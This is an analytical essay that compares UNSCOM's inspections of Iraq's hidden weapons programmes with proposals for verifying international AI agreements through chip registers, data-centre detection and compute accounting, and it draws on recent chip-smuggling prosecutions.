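In 1991 the staff of Rihab Taha, who had led Iraq's work on bacterial weapons, dumped deactivated anthrax and probably at least one other agent at Radwaniyah, within sight of a presidential palace and surrounded by Special Republican Guard barracks. They never declared it. According to the Iraq Survey Group, they said this was mainly because they were afraid to tell the regime where they had dumped it. UNSCOM knew only that some anthrax was unaccounted for. The people who could have explained the gap were hiding the dumping from their own government as well as from the UN, and it is unclear how high up anyone knew.

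Iraq also wanted to keep the ability to rebuild its weapons after they were gone. Several sources told the Iraq Survey Group that between 1991 and 1996 the Al Hakam plant made a biological pesticide partly as cover for keeping its equipment and skills. The plant could dry the pesticide's bacteria into particles too small for efficient use as a pesticide, and nobody gave the group a good explanation for this.

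### How good the evidence was

The investigators worked from interviews, captured papers and site visits. They set senior prisoners written "homework", which several completed at length, and compared the answers with documents and other people's accounts. This sometimes worked well. When they showed Vice President Taha Yassin Ramadan a captured document about his role in allocating oil contracts, he gave details of the corruption involved.

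But the prisoners expected to face trial. Many pretended to know little or repeated what the interrogators already knew. Ali Hassan al-Majid, notorious for chemical attacks on the Kurds, talked freely but told interrogators nothing substantial. On some questions about the arms industry, they had only a few senior people to ask. Looting had also damaged the physical evidence. A former intelligence official said colleagues had made ricin, a poison from castor beans, at one plant. The investigators confirmed that the building existed, but looters had stripped it, so they could not confirm that ricin had been made there.

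The conclusion that Iraq had no large stocks is better supported than any explanation of its behaviour. Many separate searches and interviews supported that conclusion, and large stocks would have needed factories, storage and staff. Explanations of Iraq's motives depend heavily on what people remembered or chose to say. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, Saddam had no written plan for reviving his weapons and conveyed his wishes through occasional spoken remarks, so investigators had no official policy to check witnesses' accounts against.

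### The food laboratory and the briefcase

One of UNSCOM's best-known discoveries may have had an innocent explanation. The Herald's *So does Saddam have hidden weapons of mass destruction* describes an unannounced visit to Iraq's Food and Drug Examination Laboratory in Baghdad by Diane Seaman, an American microbiologist who worked for UNSCOM. She skipped the usual tea with the director and ran upstairs to the administrative office, where two SSO men were stuffing papers into briefcases. They ran, and she cornered them in a laboratory and wrestled the briefcases from them before three colleagues arrived to help.

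The Herald dates this to 25 September 1996, but other accounts put it in September 1997. The later date fits better because UNSCOM sent a large team to pursue the matter in January 1998.

According to The Herald, the papers described a project to turn *Clostridium perfringens* into a weapon. The bacterium causes gas gangrene, a severe wound infection. Iraq had worked on it before the Gulf War under the name "Agent G", and Iraqi scientists first produced spores in March 1990 and tested them on animals. Papers about the same organism, found years later in the hands of Saddam's security service, looked like proof that the work had continued.

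*Clostridium perfringens* is also a common cause of food poisoning, so a laboratory that checks a ruler's food for poison or spoilage has an ordinary reason to test for it. The SSO's food laboratory had departments of chemistry and biology. The Ministry of Trade had originally set it up for the SSO, and Iraq had declared it under the ministry. The Iraq Survey Group thought that admitting the SSO owned the laboratory would have increased distrust between Iraq and the inspectors.

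The SSO laboratory may have been where Seaman found the briefcases, but the Iraq Survey Group's description of it does not mention her or the papers, and the building she searched had a different name from anything in that description. The connection is an inference from three facts: SSO officers were removing papers from a food laboratory, the papers concerned a bacterium that contaminates food, and the group found nothing to suggest that weapons research on that bacterium continued after 1991. Food testing seems a better explanation for the papers than a secret weapons project, but confirming this would require seeing their full contents.

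Inspectors who accepted food testing as the full explanation for a laboratory's secrecy could have missed a second laboratory in the same building. In 1992 an SSO employee responsible for checking Saddam's food worked at Baghdad's Central Public Health Laboratory. Another employee there later told the Iraq Survey Group that the Mukhabarat had run its own laboratory in the building for several years. Before an UNSCOM inspection in 1998, staff moved secret documents to the director's house. In December 2002, while UNMOVIC was in the country, the laboratory was completely emptied.

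The documents may also have contained evidence of a crime. In January 1998 UNSCOM searched the headquarters of the General Security Service and Abu Ghraib prison for records of chemical and biological experiments on prisoners. A former weapons scientist told the Iraq Survey Group that a General Security laboratory had made 150 millilitres of aflatoxin in 1994 for tests on people. The group had only his account. If it was true, Iraq had a strong reason to keep inspectors out even if it had no weapons stockpile.

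The SSO had reason to be secretive about food, since anyone who learned how the laboratory worked would know which poisons it might miss. An inspector who saw two men running down a corridor with briefcases could not have guessed this. Iraq could have helped by letting a few inspectors check the laboratory's test records in confidence, but Qusay did not intend to admit even that the SSO owned the laboratory.

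### "Misreading Intentions"

The CIA reviewed its own mistakes in several studies between 2005 and 2006. The one about deception, *Misreading Intentions*, became public in 2012. The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, had noticed it in a footnote to a Senate report and requested it. The CIA took almost six years to release a censored copy. The Archive dates the study to 5 January 2006, while the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (2006) gives 10 April.

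The CIA's analysts now thought that the inspections of 1991 had shocked Iraq's leaders, who had expected them to last a few weeks and had not expected to have to comply. The leaders panicked and secretly destroyed most of what they had not declared, along with the records they later needed to show that the weapons were gone.

In the CIA's revised view, Hussein Kamel's defection in August 1995 changed Iraq's policy. Iraq's leaders feared what he would reveal, decided that they could no longer sustain large hidden programmes and began to disclose more. To save face, they blamed Kamel for the earlier lies. The new admissions proved that the old declarations had been false, so inspectors asked what else was missing. Disappointed by this reaction, Iraqi leaders concluded that the inspections were political and would never lead to the end of sanctions.

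The same conduct therefore supported two opposite accounts:

| What Iraq did | The CIA's later explanation | How it looked at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed weapons and records in 1991 | Panic at intrusive inspections | Iraq had no proof, so it might still have the weapons |
| Disclosed more after August 1995 | A real change of policy | Iraq had lied before and was admitting only what it had to |
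| Protected secret sites and offices | Concern for security and reputation | The sites contained weapons |

Analysts had seen Iraq "cheat and retreat" so often, giving up only what inspectors were about to find, that they took its more genuine moves towards openness as further examples of this. The CIA described these moves as "clumsy but genuine" (quoted in Time, 2012). The National Security Archive's *A Classified CIA Mea Culpa on Iraq* (2012) quotes the agency's reviewers, who wrote that analysts had spent too little time considering whether Iraq had changed, and that Iraq's statements by the end of 1995 were "for the most part, accurate".

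There were serious exceptions to "for the most part". That November, UNSCOM caught Iraq secretly buying missile guidance equipment, and Iraq kept up its false story about the chicken farm until August 1996. An analyst who decided in early 1996 that Iraq was now telling the truth would have had to ignore recent lies as well as older ones.

The CIA's reviewers also considered whether Iraq had hidden everything too well to be found. They thought that an operation large enough to protect active weapons programmes should have left at least some references in logistics papers or tapes. The regime had left such traces of its genocide and its use of chemical weapons, which were equally damaging. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, by 2006 the US military had collected more than 26 million pages of documents and over ten terabytes of recordings and computer data, and had processed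 part of this material.

This is good evidence against a large programme, which would have needed budgets, purchases and staff. It is weaker evidence against a few hidden items, because SSO convoys had passed through checkpoints without papers and much of the concealment in 1991 had relied on spoken orders. Similarly, CIA analysts thought that Iraq had probably destroyed its last Scuds in 1991, but they could not find definitive proof even with the country under occupation.

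### The cheater's dilemma

Scholars have since used Iraqi records to explain why Iraq kept acting as if it were hiding weapons. Gregory Koblentz's *Saddam versus the Inspectors* (2018) emphasised regime security, since the organisations that had hidden Saddam's weapons also protected him. This explains well why Iraq cooperated with most visits in 1997 and 1998 but resisted visits to security offices and palaces. Fear of a coup or an American strike would produce that pattern, but so would weapons hidden at those sites.

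Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) examines how a state that has cheated and then stopped decides how much of its past to admit. Full disclosure might satisfy the inspectors, but it also confirms that the state cheated and may lead to more punishment. If it keeps quiet, the gaps in its account remain and the inspectors keep looking.

A simple calculation shows when disclosure is worth the risk. Let p be the chance that the other side accepts a disclosure as complete, B the benefit if it does and C the cost if it responds with more suspicion. Compared with staying silent, disclosure pays when:

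p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (B + C)

If the benefit of an accepted disclosure equals the harm from a rejected one, the state should disclose only if it thinks acceptance more likely than not. If the harm is three times the benefit, it needs to be more than 75 per cent confident of acceptance. Iraq's lies made acceptance less likely, because inspectors had heard "final" declarations before. American policy also reduced the benefit of disclosing, because disarmament alone might not end the oil embargo.

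The calculation wrongly treats Iraq as a single decision-maker. Braut-Hegghammer also found that Saddam's government had trouble getting its own officials to cooperate with inspectors after its policy changed. People who had spent years under orders to hide things had reason to distrust a new order to reveal them. For example, the keepers of the anthrax near the palace expected the truth to put them in danger whatever Baghdad's policy was.

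Steve Coll describes another misunderstanding in *The Achilles Trap* (2024), a history that draws on recordings of Saddam's meetings. Saddam overestimated the CIA's abilities and assumed it knew he had no weapons. He therefore took American accusations as a pretext for overthrowing him and believed no paperwork would change that aim.

Of these explanations, regime security best explains which buildings Iraq defended, and the cheater's dilemma best explains why its declarations were incomplete. A deliberate bluff towards Iran probably mattered less, because Iraq told the world, including Iran, for years that it had no banned weapons. Saddam could benefit from Iranian doubts without planning a bluff, and his statement to the FBI is consistent with the view that he was merely content to leave those doubts in place.

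### Whether suspicion was reasonable

People who defend the earlier suspicion point out that they had to judge Iraq without its files. The WMD Commission, a US presidential inquiry that sharply criticised the intelligence agencies, acknowledged that their work had been hard because Iraq had a ruthless security system and practised sophisticated deception, and the United States had no embassy there. Iraq's government had also hidden an entire biological weapons programme until 1995, so it could no longer expect to be believed without proof.

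Three Republican senators, Pat Roberts, Orrin Hatch and Saxby Chambliss, added in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence report that the agencies had reached similar conclusions before George W. Bush took office. In January 1999 analysts believed that Iraq had chemical stockpiles, though they did not know their size, location, nature or condition. In December 2000 they put the stock of chemical agent at 100 tons or less. These earlier assessments are a fair answer to the charge that the agencies invented the suspicion to justify the war. They also show that the agencies were confident of a stockpile they knew little about.

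The Carnegie Endowment (2004) judged that before 2002 the agencies had been broadly right about Iraq's nuclear weapons and missiles but had overestimated its chemical and biological weapons. This may be because they had not allowed for old agents losing their strength. A later review published by the CIA found that prewar judgments relied heavily on information from before late 1998 and on long-held, untested assumptions.

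UNMOVIC's inspections tested whether Iraq had hidden weapons. Suppose someone was 90 per cent sure that it had, and that if so, each search of a suspected site had a one in ten chance of finding some. If Iraq did have hidden weapons, the chance of finding nothing in 30 such searches would be about 4 per cent (0.9 to the power of 30). After 30 searches that found nothing, that person's confidence should fall from 90 to about 28 per cent.

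These numbers are invented, and the real searches were not independent. If the tips all came from the same mistaken source, 30 failed searches would mostly discredit that source. If Iraq had been getting warnings, each failure would also have been weaker evidence that it had no weapons, which is why Blix's statement about advance notice mattered. But unless the inspectors had very little chance of finding weapons that were there, their failure to find any should have made people somewhat less confident that Iraq had them.

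Suspicion was therefore easier to defend in 1996 than in March 2003. In 1996 UNSCOM had just uncovered four years of organised deception and was still catching Iraq in new lies. By 2003 the inspectors had regained access, were reaching sites without apparent warning and were not finding the weapons that governments had told them to expect. The remaining gaps in Iraq's accounts justified more inspections but did not show that the weapons existed. After the destruction of 1991, Iraq may have had no papers left to fill those gaps.

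## 2023–2026: inspecting AI chips that can be moved

Before the Gulf War, Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite regular IAEA inspections of the sites it had declared. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) traces how this failure led governments to strengthen nuclear inspections and considers whether a similar system could work for AI.

Under the stronger rules, states report where their nuclear material is, and inspectors measure it, check the layout of buildings and install surveillance equipment. To find secret sites, inspectors still rely heavily on tips from intelligence agencies, as UNSCOM did. Baker found that the strongest nuclear inspection systems had no known major failures. But they had faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating, and nobody can count violations that went undetected.

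Baker concluded that states could verify rules on training large AI models if they prepared for it. They would need ways to check chips without exposing the owners' secrets, and an early, incomplete inspection system whose gaps they could close quickly once they wanted to. He also warned that states would probably accept less intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons, because in 2023 they gave AI security a fairly low priority.

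### What moves and what stays

An inspector of AI hardware would look for AI chips and the servers and racks that hold them. Workers can unplug all of these and put them on a lorry. The electrical substation, the cooling plant and the building stay behind, much as the cranes and wiring stayed when Iraq removed its calutrons.

The fixed equipment also makes a large data centre visible from outside. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) write in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that satellites could detect cooling units and waste heat, and that a site's electricity use could give a rough estimate of the computing done there. They caution that such estimates may reveal only large violations, and that an owner could disguise a data centre as another heavy user of power.

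The most detailed recent proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set it out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They measure computing capacity in units of one H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. They judge that a data centre with 100,000 H100s is easy to find and that one with 10,000 is probably also fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and think fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

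These are estimates, not the results of trials, and Iraq gives some reason for caution. Analysts overlooked Tarmiya despite its power supply of more than 100 megawatts, and a data centre with 10,000 chips needs much less power. But analysts searching for AI data centres today know what they are looking for and can use better sensors.

### Moving 10,000 chips

A rough calculation shows how quickly an owner could clear such a site. It covers two common arrangements, eight-chip servers and large racks in which 72 chips work as a single machine. The weights, power, lorry loads and working times are assumed round numbers, not measurements from a real data centre.

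| | Eight-chip servers | 72-chip racks |
|---|---|---|
| Servers to remove | 1,250 | None separately |
| Racks | 313, with four servers in each | 139 |
| Assumed weight | 130 kg per server | 1.4 tonnes per rack |
| Total weight | About 163 tonnes | About 195 tonnes |
| Assumed power | 10 kW per server | 120 kW per rack |
| Total power, without cooling | 12.5 MW | About 16.7 MW |
| Assumed lorry load | 60 servers | 14 racks |
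| Lorry loads | 21 | 10 |
| Assumed work | Two people for 30 minutes per server | Four people for 2 hours per rack |
| Time for 100 workers | 12.5 hours | 12 hours |

The times come from this formula:

hours = number of units × hours per unit ÷ number of teams

The servers would take 1,250 × 0.5 ÷ 50 = 12.5 hours. The same calculation gives about 11 hours for the racks, but they would take 12 because the last few need a full two-hour turn. The lorries could load while the work continued if the site had enough loading bays.

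The working times are the least certain figures. If each server took an hour, the job would take 25 hours. Three hundred workers might in theory finish in about four hours, but they would soon be queuing for lifts and corridors. The owner would also have to weigh speed against the risk of damaging the chips. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 10,000 would cost roughly $310 million.

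The convoy would be small by Iraqi standards. Kay counted more than 85 vehicles leaving Fallujah with the calutron equipment, while 10,000 chips would need between 10 and 21 lorries. The notice and delays that Iraq obtained would have been enough to remove many of them:

| Notice or delay in Iraq | Time | Chips removed in eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|
| Wait in central Baghdad, September 1997 | 50 minutes | 400 |
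| Wait at a Republican Guard site, March 1996 | 4 hours | 3,200 |
| Notice for helicopter flights | 15 hours | All 10,000 |
| Notice under Blix's rule, June 1991 | 24 hours | All 10,000 |

These figures assume that the workers and lorries are ready when the warning comes. They also ignore anyone watching the exits.

Even 400 chips would matter under the draft treaty, which would forbid any training run that used more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (individual calculations). Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach this limit. At the same efficiency, 400 would need about 29 days and 10,000 about 28 hours.

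But the removed chips could not do any of this on a lorry. Their owner would need a second building with enough cooling, network equipment and electricity (at least 12 megawatts for 10,000 chips). A state that wanted to cheat would therefore do better to equip a secret site before the inspectors arrived.

### Finding data centres that nobody has declared

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend concentrating on the chips rather than searching for hidden data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could track each chip from the factory. Finding hidden data centres is harder, and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so a cheater may not need a single large building.

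The resulting account would resemble UNSCOM's material balance:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips in the register − chips destroyed under supervision − small holdings that need no registration

Chips that companies had sold before the agreement began would be difficult to account for. Suppose manufacturers had sold 10 million, and sales records and inspections accounted for 99 per cent of them. The missing one per cent would be 100,000 chips, enough for ten secret sites with 10,000 each. Some would be broken, misrecorded or sitting in small offices, but inspectors could not tell how many, just as UNSCOM could not tell from import figures where Iraq's missing growth medium had gone.

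Under the draft treaty, every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Governments would find the smaller data centres through compulsory reporting, sales records and interviews with the technicians who build them, with international inspectors overseeing the search. This could work well against a company hiding chips from its own government, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be enough if the government itself is doing the hiding, as in Iraq. In that case the inspectors would need intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which one state demands access to a suspected site in another.

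Under the draft, an Executive Council would have to approve challenge inspections. The council would at first consist of the United States and China and would decide by consensus. If consensus were required for every challenge, either country could block an inspection on its own territory. UNSCOM did not face this obstacle in Iraq, because it chose its own targets and Iraq had no vote in the Security Council.

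Hidden rooms inside a declared data centre are a more manageable problem. Nuclear inspectors already compare a building's layout with its declared plans, and AI inspectors could also compare electricity use with the declared equipment. If a site drew 20 megawatts and its declared machines and cooling accounted for only 15, the rest could run about 4,000 chips at the 1.25 kilowatts per chip assumed above. Under the draft treaty, states should avoid mixing AI chips with other computers, mainly to make it easier to check what the chips are doing. Keeping them separate would also make the electricity figures easier to interpret.

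### Keeping track of chips between visits

UNSCOM usually had to work out what had left a building after it had gone. The AI proposals try to prevent this by requiring permission before anything moves. In the draft treaty, Scher and colleagues include the following rules:

- Each state keeps a register of its chip groups, with locations, types, quantities, network links and, where available, serial numbers. It updates the register at least every 90 days.
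- It gives 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips and waits for approval. Inspectors may watch the move.
- It does not rotate small, unregistered groups of chips between sites to avoid monitoring.
- It counts broken chips as working ones until inspectors have certified their destruction.

Under the 14-day rule, a chip that arrives at a site cannot lawfully leave for at least two weeks. During that time inspectors could count the chips at several sites without the owner showing them the same ones twice. The rule also makes unapproved movement a violation in itself, as Resolution 707 did in Iraq. In an emergency, states could move chips first and report it afterwards. A state could misuse this exception by claiming a fire or a security threat, although inspectors would then check where the chips had gone.

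The destruction rule would prevent a repeat of Iraq's secret destruction of July 1991, because scrapped chips could be removed from the account only with a certificate.

A register alone cannot stop an owner from moving chips. The owner could remove them just after an update and have almost 90 days before the next one, while a prohibited training run on 10,000 chips might take little more than a day. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras to make sure the declared chips do not leave. This requires physical access but no new technology.

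Inspectors could also check everything that leaves through the gates. Baker lists continuous monitoring of a site's perimeter and exits among the methods used in nuclear arms control. This would be easier than watching every room of a data centre, because even a few hundred chips fill a lorry when they are still in their servers. Loose chips are much smaller, so guards would also need the power to search bags and parcels, which the inspectors outside the Agriculture Ministry lacked in 1992.

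Permanent monitoring would also make travel time less important. The draft treaty suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any declared chip group within 12 hours from at least one international airport. That is about as long as the 100 workers in the example would need to empty the building. Inspectors arriving from abroad might find only racks and cables if the host government knew their destination when they landed. Scher and colleagues would initially give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, which avoids this problem at declared sites. The problem would still arise at a suspected secret site, where inspectors would have no cameras and might need hours to arrive.

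A more ambitious idea is to have each chip report its location. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which a chip answers signals from servers around the world, and the servers time the replies. No signal travels faster than light, so the greatest possible distance is:

distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

A chip that replies to a server in two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of it. The chip is usually much closer than that, because real networks are slower than light in a vacuum. An owner can make the chip appear further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it appear nearer. Using several servers can narrow the area, though not usually to a particular room.

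The method depends on a secret digital key inside the chip, which proves that the reply came from that chip. Anyone who extracted the key could send false replies from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering before inspectors could rely on the system. In 2025 Scher and colleagues saw no significant recent progress on such mechanisms, and still expected a robust version to take two to five years. Cameras and people at the exits are a better choice for an agreement that has to start soon.

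### Export checks and dummy servers

No international body inspects AI chips yet, but the United States restricts their sale to China, and its officials sometimes check whether foreign buyers still have the chips they bought. Wasil and colleagues point to an earlier example of such checks, the State Department's Blue Lantern programme, which checks arms exports before licensing, before shipment and after delivery.

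In March 2026, American prosecutors described an elaborate attempt to defeat such checks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced charges against Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun, and identified Liaw as a co-founder of an American server manufacturer. Supermicro confirmed in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that it is the manufacturer and said that it is not a defendant.

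According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming it would use them itself. Prosecutors allege that a logistics company repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. That sum would buy about 16,000 H100s at the price Scher and colleagues give, but the true number of chips was probably lower because complete servers cost more than the chips inside them.

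If the allegation is right, thousands of chips moved as ordinary freight over a few weeks. Nobody was watching the building, so the owner did not need a hundred workers to empty it overnight. An inspection system focused on stopping sudden convoys could miss slower diversion like this.

Prosecutors say the defendants later deceived inspectors by putting thousands of dummy servers, which looked real but did not work, where the buyer was supposed to be storing its purchases. Supermicro carried out an audit in August 2025. TechRadar, summarising the indictment, reports that the auditor was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment that the buyer had paid for, and that Sun sent photographs and videos of the dummies instead.

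According to TechRadar, the US Commerce Department then told Supermicro that the buyer was diverting servers to China. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates the next staged inspection to December 2025. A Commerce Department officer took part, and the indictment accuses Sun of making false statements to the officer. Before the visit, Sun and a broker allegedly moved labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes, and surveillance cameras recorded them. The inspection did not clear the buyer, and the department put a hold on its shipments.

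Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice. His plea does not establish that Liaw or Chang is guilty. In March, the Justice Department described Chang as a fugitive. Liaw's trial has moved to March 2027 (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). His lawyer had argued that Supermicro's response to a subpoena could produce documents useful to the defence, as Fortune (2026) also reported.

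The alleged dummies expose a weakness in a chip register. Stickers identify a box, so an inspector who compares them with a list may be checking only the stickers. It would be safer to choose some servers at random, switch them on and have the chips perform a calculation. If a fraction f of the servers are dummies and the inspector tests n of them, the chance of missing every dummy is approximately:

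(1 − f)ⁿ

If half the servers were fake, an inspector who tested ten would find no fakes about once in a thousand times. If one in twenty were fake, the inspector would find none about 60 per cent of the time, and would need to test 59 to bring this below 5 per cent. The inspector would have to choose the servers personally. The test needs electricity, and a warehouse may not have enough to run many machines at once, but inspectors could test a few at a time.

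The August audit shows why photographs taken by the inspected company are a poor substitute for a visit. Cameras are useful only if inspectors control where they point and can trust the recording. The cameras that recorded the alleged relabelling gave investigators evidence against Sun, but they did not stop the preparations.

The preparations also indicate that the buyer knew in advance about the Commerce Department's visit. A surprise inspection would have made relabelling harder, although the dummies might already have been in place from the August audit. The officials had the advantage of already suspecting this buyer.

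A case in Taiwan shows how fixed equipment can help inspectors. UDN's *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿* reports that prosecutors charged eight people in August 2026 over 130 Supermicro servers. In September 2025, Nvidia and Supermicro had sent staff to check the site where the buyer planned to install them. Prosecutors say a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch concealed that the rented hall could not support 130 such machines. At the 10 kilowatts per server assumed earlier, they would need 1.3 megawatts, and newer chips may need more. An independent engineer could have measured the hall's power supply without examining any chips.

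Customs officials demanded an export permit for the last 56 servers, which were to leave Taiwan for Japan. Prosecutors say the false papers in the application then exposed the scheme. Officials could make this exit check at the border without knowing in advance where the servers would end up. A project manager at the company that owned the hall denies the charges and compares the company's role to a landlord's.

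American cases also show the value of checking buyers before delivery. Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty to smuggling in a case involving $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). His company had almost no assets but received more than $50 million in transfers that prosecutors traced to China. Bank records could have raised suspicion before anyone inspected a shipment. In a separate case, prosecutors accused three people of trying to send chips to China through Thailand, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. Nvidia told the trade publication CRN that the buyers had failed its checks and received no chips from it (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). Nvidia has an interest in showing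 that its checks work, and the known cases don't show how many smugglers passed them.

Investigators also depend on suppliers for records. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reports that in November 2026 Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complained that Supermicro had given only limited help with the ministry's investigation into server purchases, while the company said it had been responsive. An AI inspectorate could use sales records the way UNSCOM did, but only if manufacturers were required to give inspectors access to them.

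### A negotiated agreement between rivals

The Iraqi inspection system depended on Iraq's military defeat and an embargo. The United States and China would have to accept AI inspections voluntarily, and either could leave if it decided that the burdens were too great. The draft treaty would let the parties disable a state's chips if it persistently violated the treaty, but doing so to a nuclear power would be far more dangerous than bombing Iraq was in 1998.

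A negotiated agreement could also produce better cooperation than an imposed one. Under its imposed inspections, Iraq gained no right to inspect anyone else. The United States and China would each give up some secrecy in return for access to the other's data centres, so a government that blocked a visit could expect its own inspectors to be blocked too. This would give both sides a reason to obey the rules as long as they valued the agreement. Both may also be reluctant to demand an intrusive search that they would not want to accept at home.

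Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. A weaker system might be easier to negotiate, and Baker notes that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Chip registers and exit checks could come first, with wider rights to search undeclared sites later. However, a state could use the early years to build up a secret stock of chips.

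Commercial secrecy would make access to data centres more sensitive than access to most Iraqi factories. A data centre may hold customers' private data, a company's unreleased models and the software it uses to train them. The draft treaty therefore restricts inspectors at training facilities much more than the Iraqi terms did. They could examine data there under supervision but could not take away data or storage devices. Baker argues that these concerns could become manageable if engineers develop ways to inspect chips without revealing what the chips are computing. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

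Spying would remain a danger. UNSCOM's dependence on American intelligence gave Iraq a strong argument against it, regardless of what Iraq was hiding. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would each openly run their own verification efforts alongside the international body, so neither could claim to be surprised that the other's inspectors reported home. But a company with valuable model weights would still have good reason to keep inspectors away from its machines, so a refusal to admit them would be weak evidence of cheating, as it was at Iraq's security offices.

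AI chips also have many lawful uses. A Scud hidden in a shed after April 1991 was a violation regardless of its owner or purpose, but a server helping a hospital read scans would look the same from the outside as one training a prohibited model. Inspectors would have to consider how many chips there were, how they were connected and what they were doing. The rules can also change. According to TechRadar, the United States lifted its restrictions on exports of Nvidia's H200 to China in January 2026, subject to security requirements and a 25 per cent tax, although prosecutors were still pursuing people for earlier sales.

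The biggest physical difference from Iraq is that AI chips need electricity and fast connections. A hidden missile remains dangerous in storage, but a chip can't train anything until someone installs it. Inspectors who fail to stop a lorry carrying chips therefore get a second chance to find them when the owner tries to use them. They could look for new demand on the electricity grid or waste heat from an unfamiliar building. A state could still store chips in a warehouse and wait for the agreement to collapse, but it couldn't use them in the meantime.

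Training across many small sites could weaken this advantage, since each site would use less power and attract less attention. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites of around 5,000 chips might work together on a large training run. They suggest limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips at declared sites. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but an outside connection that is fast enough to send answers to users and too slow to help train a large model. Inspectors would need physical access to install and check these limits, and they could not apply them to chips they had not found.

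## 2023–2026: inspecting digital records that can be erased or copied

Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre without learning what the chips have been computing. To find that out, they would need the owner's digital records, which are far easier to copy or destroy than the chips.

### What each record could prove

Training adjusts a model's weights over many small steps. Developers regularly save snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints, so that they can restart after a failure. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes checking a "training transcript", which combines these snapshots with the training data and settings. Other records could also help:

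| Record | What it could prove | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Training transcript | How the developer made a model, and how much computing it took | Whether there were other training runs |
| Model weights | What the model can do when inspectors test it | How many other copies exist |
| Job schedule | Which programs ran on which chips, and for how long | Whether the programs did what their labels suggest |
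| Access logs | Who opened or copied the weights | What they did with the copy |
| Messages | What the staff intended, and who knew | Whether they carried out their plans |

Job schedules are especially useful because inspectors can compare them with the number of chips. Over 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours (10,000 × 24 × 30). Scher and colleagues estimate that a training run on H100s would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations after about 280,000 chip-hours. That is 3.9 per cent of the month's total, so if the declared jobs account for only 95 per cent, the gap is big enough to hide a prohibited run. If they account for 99 per cent, the gap is too small to hide one in a single month, but a cheater could use it every month and reach the limit in four months.

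This method is called compute accounting, and it works like UNSCOM's material balance, with chip-hours in place of missiles. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that it can also expose missing records. If inspectors know how many chips a site has and that the chips ran almost continuously, the owner has to disclose every job to account for all the chip-hours.

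### How fast a model can leave the building

Suppose a model has one trillion weights and stores each as one byte. The file is then one terabyte (TB), or eight trillion bits. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits per second, copying it takes:

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

The model size and connection speed are assumptions. Baker and colleagues put the speed of links between AI servers at around 100 gigabytes per second, 80 times the speed assumed here. At that rate, copying the model to another server in the same building could take ten seconds.

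Documents are much smaller. The table below assumes 2,000 characters a page and uses the same 10-gigabit connection:

| Records | Size as plain text or weights | Time to copy |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 pages, the lower count for the car-park siege | 50 megabytes | 0.04 seconds |
| 500,000 pages, roughly the hoard at Kamel's farm | 1 gigabyte | 0.8 seconds |
| The trillion-weight model | 1 TB | 13 minutes |

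Moving half a million pages on paper requires a truck. In September 1997, Iraq kept inspectors waiting in central Baghdad for 50 minutes. In that time, this connection could have transferred almost four copies of the model.

Erasing the file can be even quicker. If the owner has encrypted it, nobody can read it without a secret key, typically 32 bytes long, so deleting every copy of the key makes the whole terabyte unreadable.

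Seizing digital evidence achieves less than seizing a weapon. Each missile UNSCOM destroyed left Iraq with one fewer, but an inspector who takes a drive containing a model has not removed the model if the owner kept another copy, and searching one building cannot rule that out. The owner also has more to fear from an inspector's copy, because a rival government that obtained the weights could run the model itself.

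Guards at the doors cannot stop the owner from sending a file out by cable. Inspectors could restrict the outside connection, much as Scher and Thiergart suggest to prevent training across several sites. If the connection were limited to 10 megabits per second, copying the model would take more than nine days. But the owner could carry the model out on a pocket-sized drive, so inspectors would have to control the doors as well as the cables.

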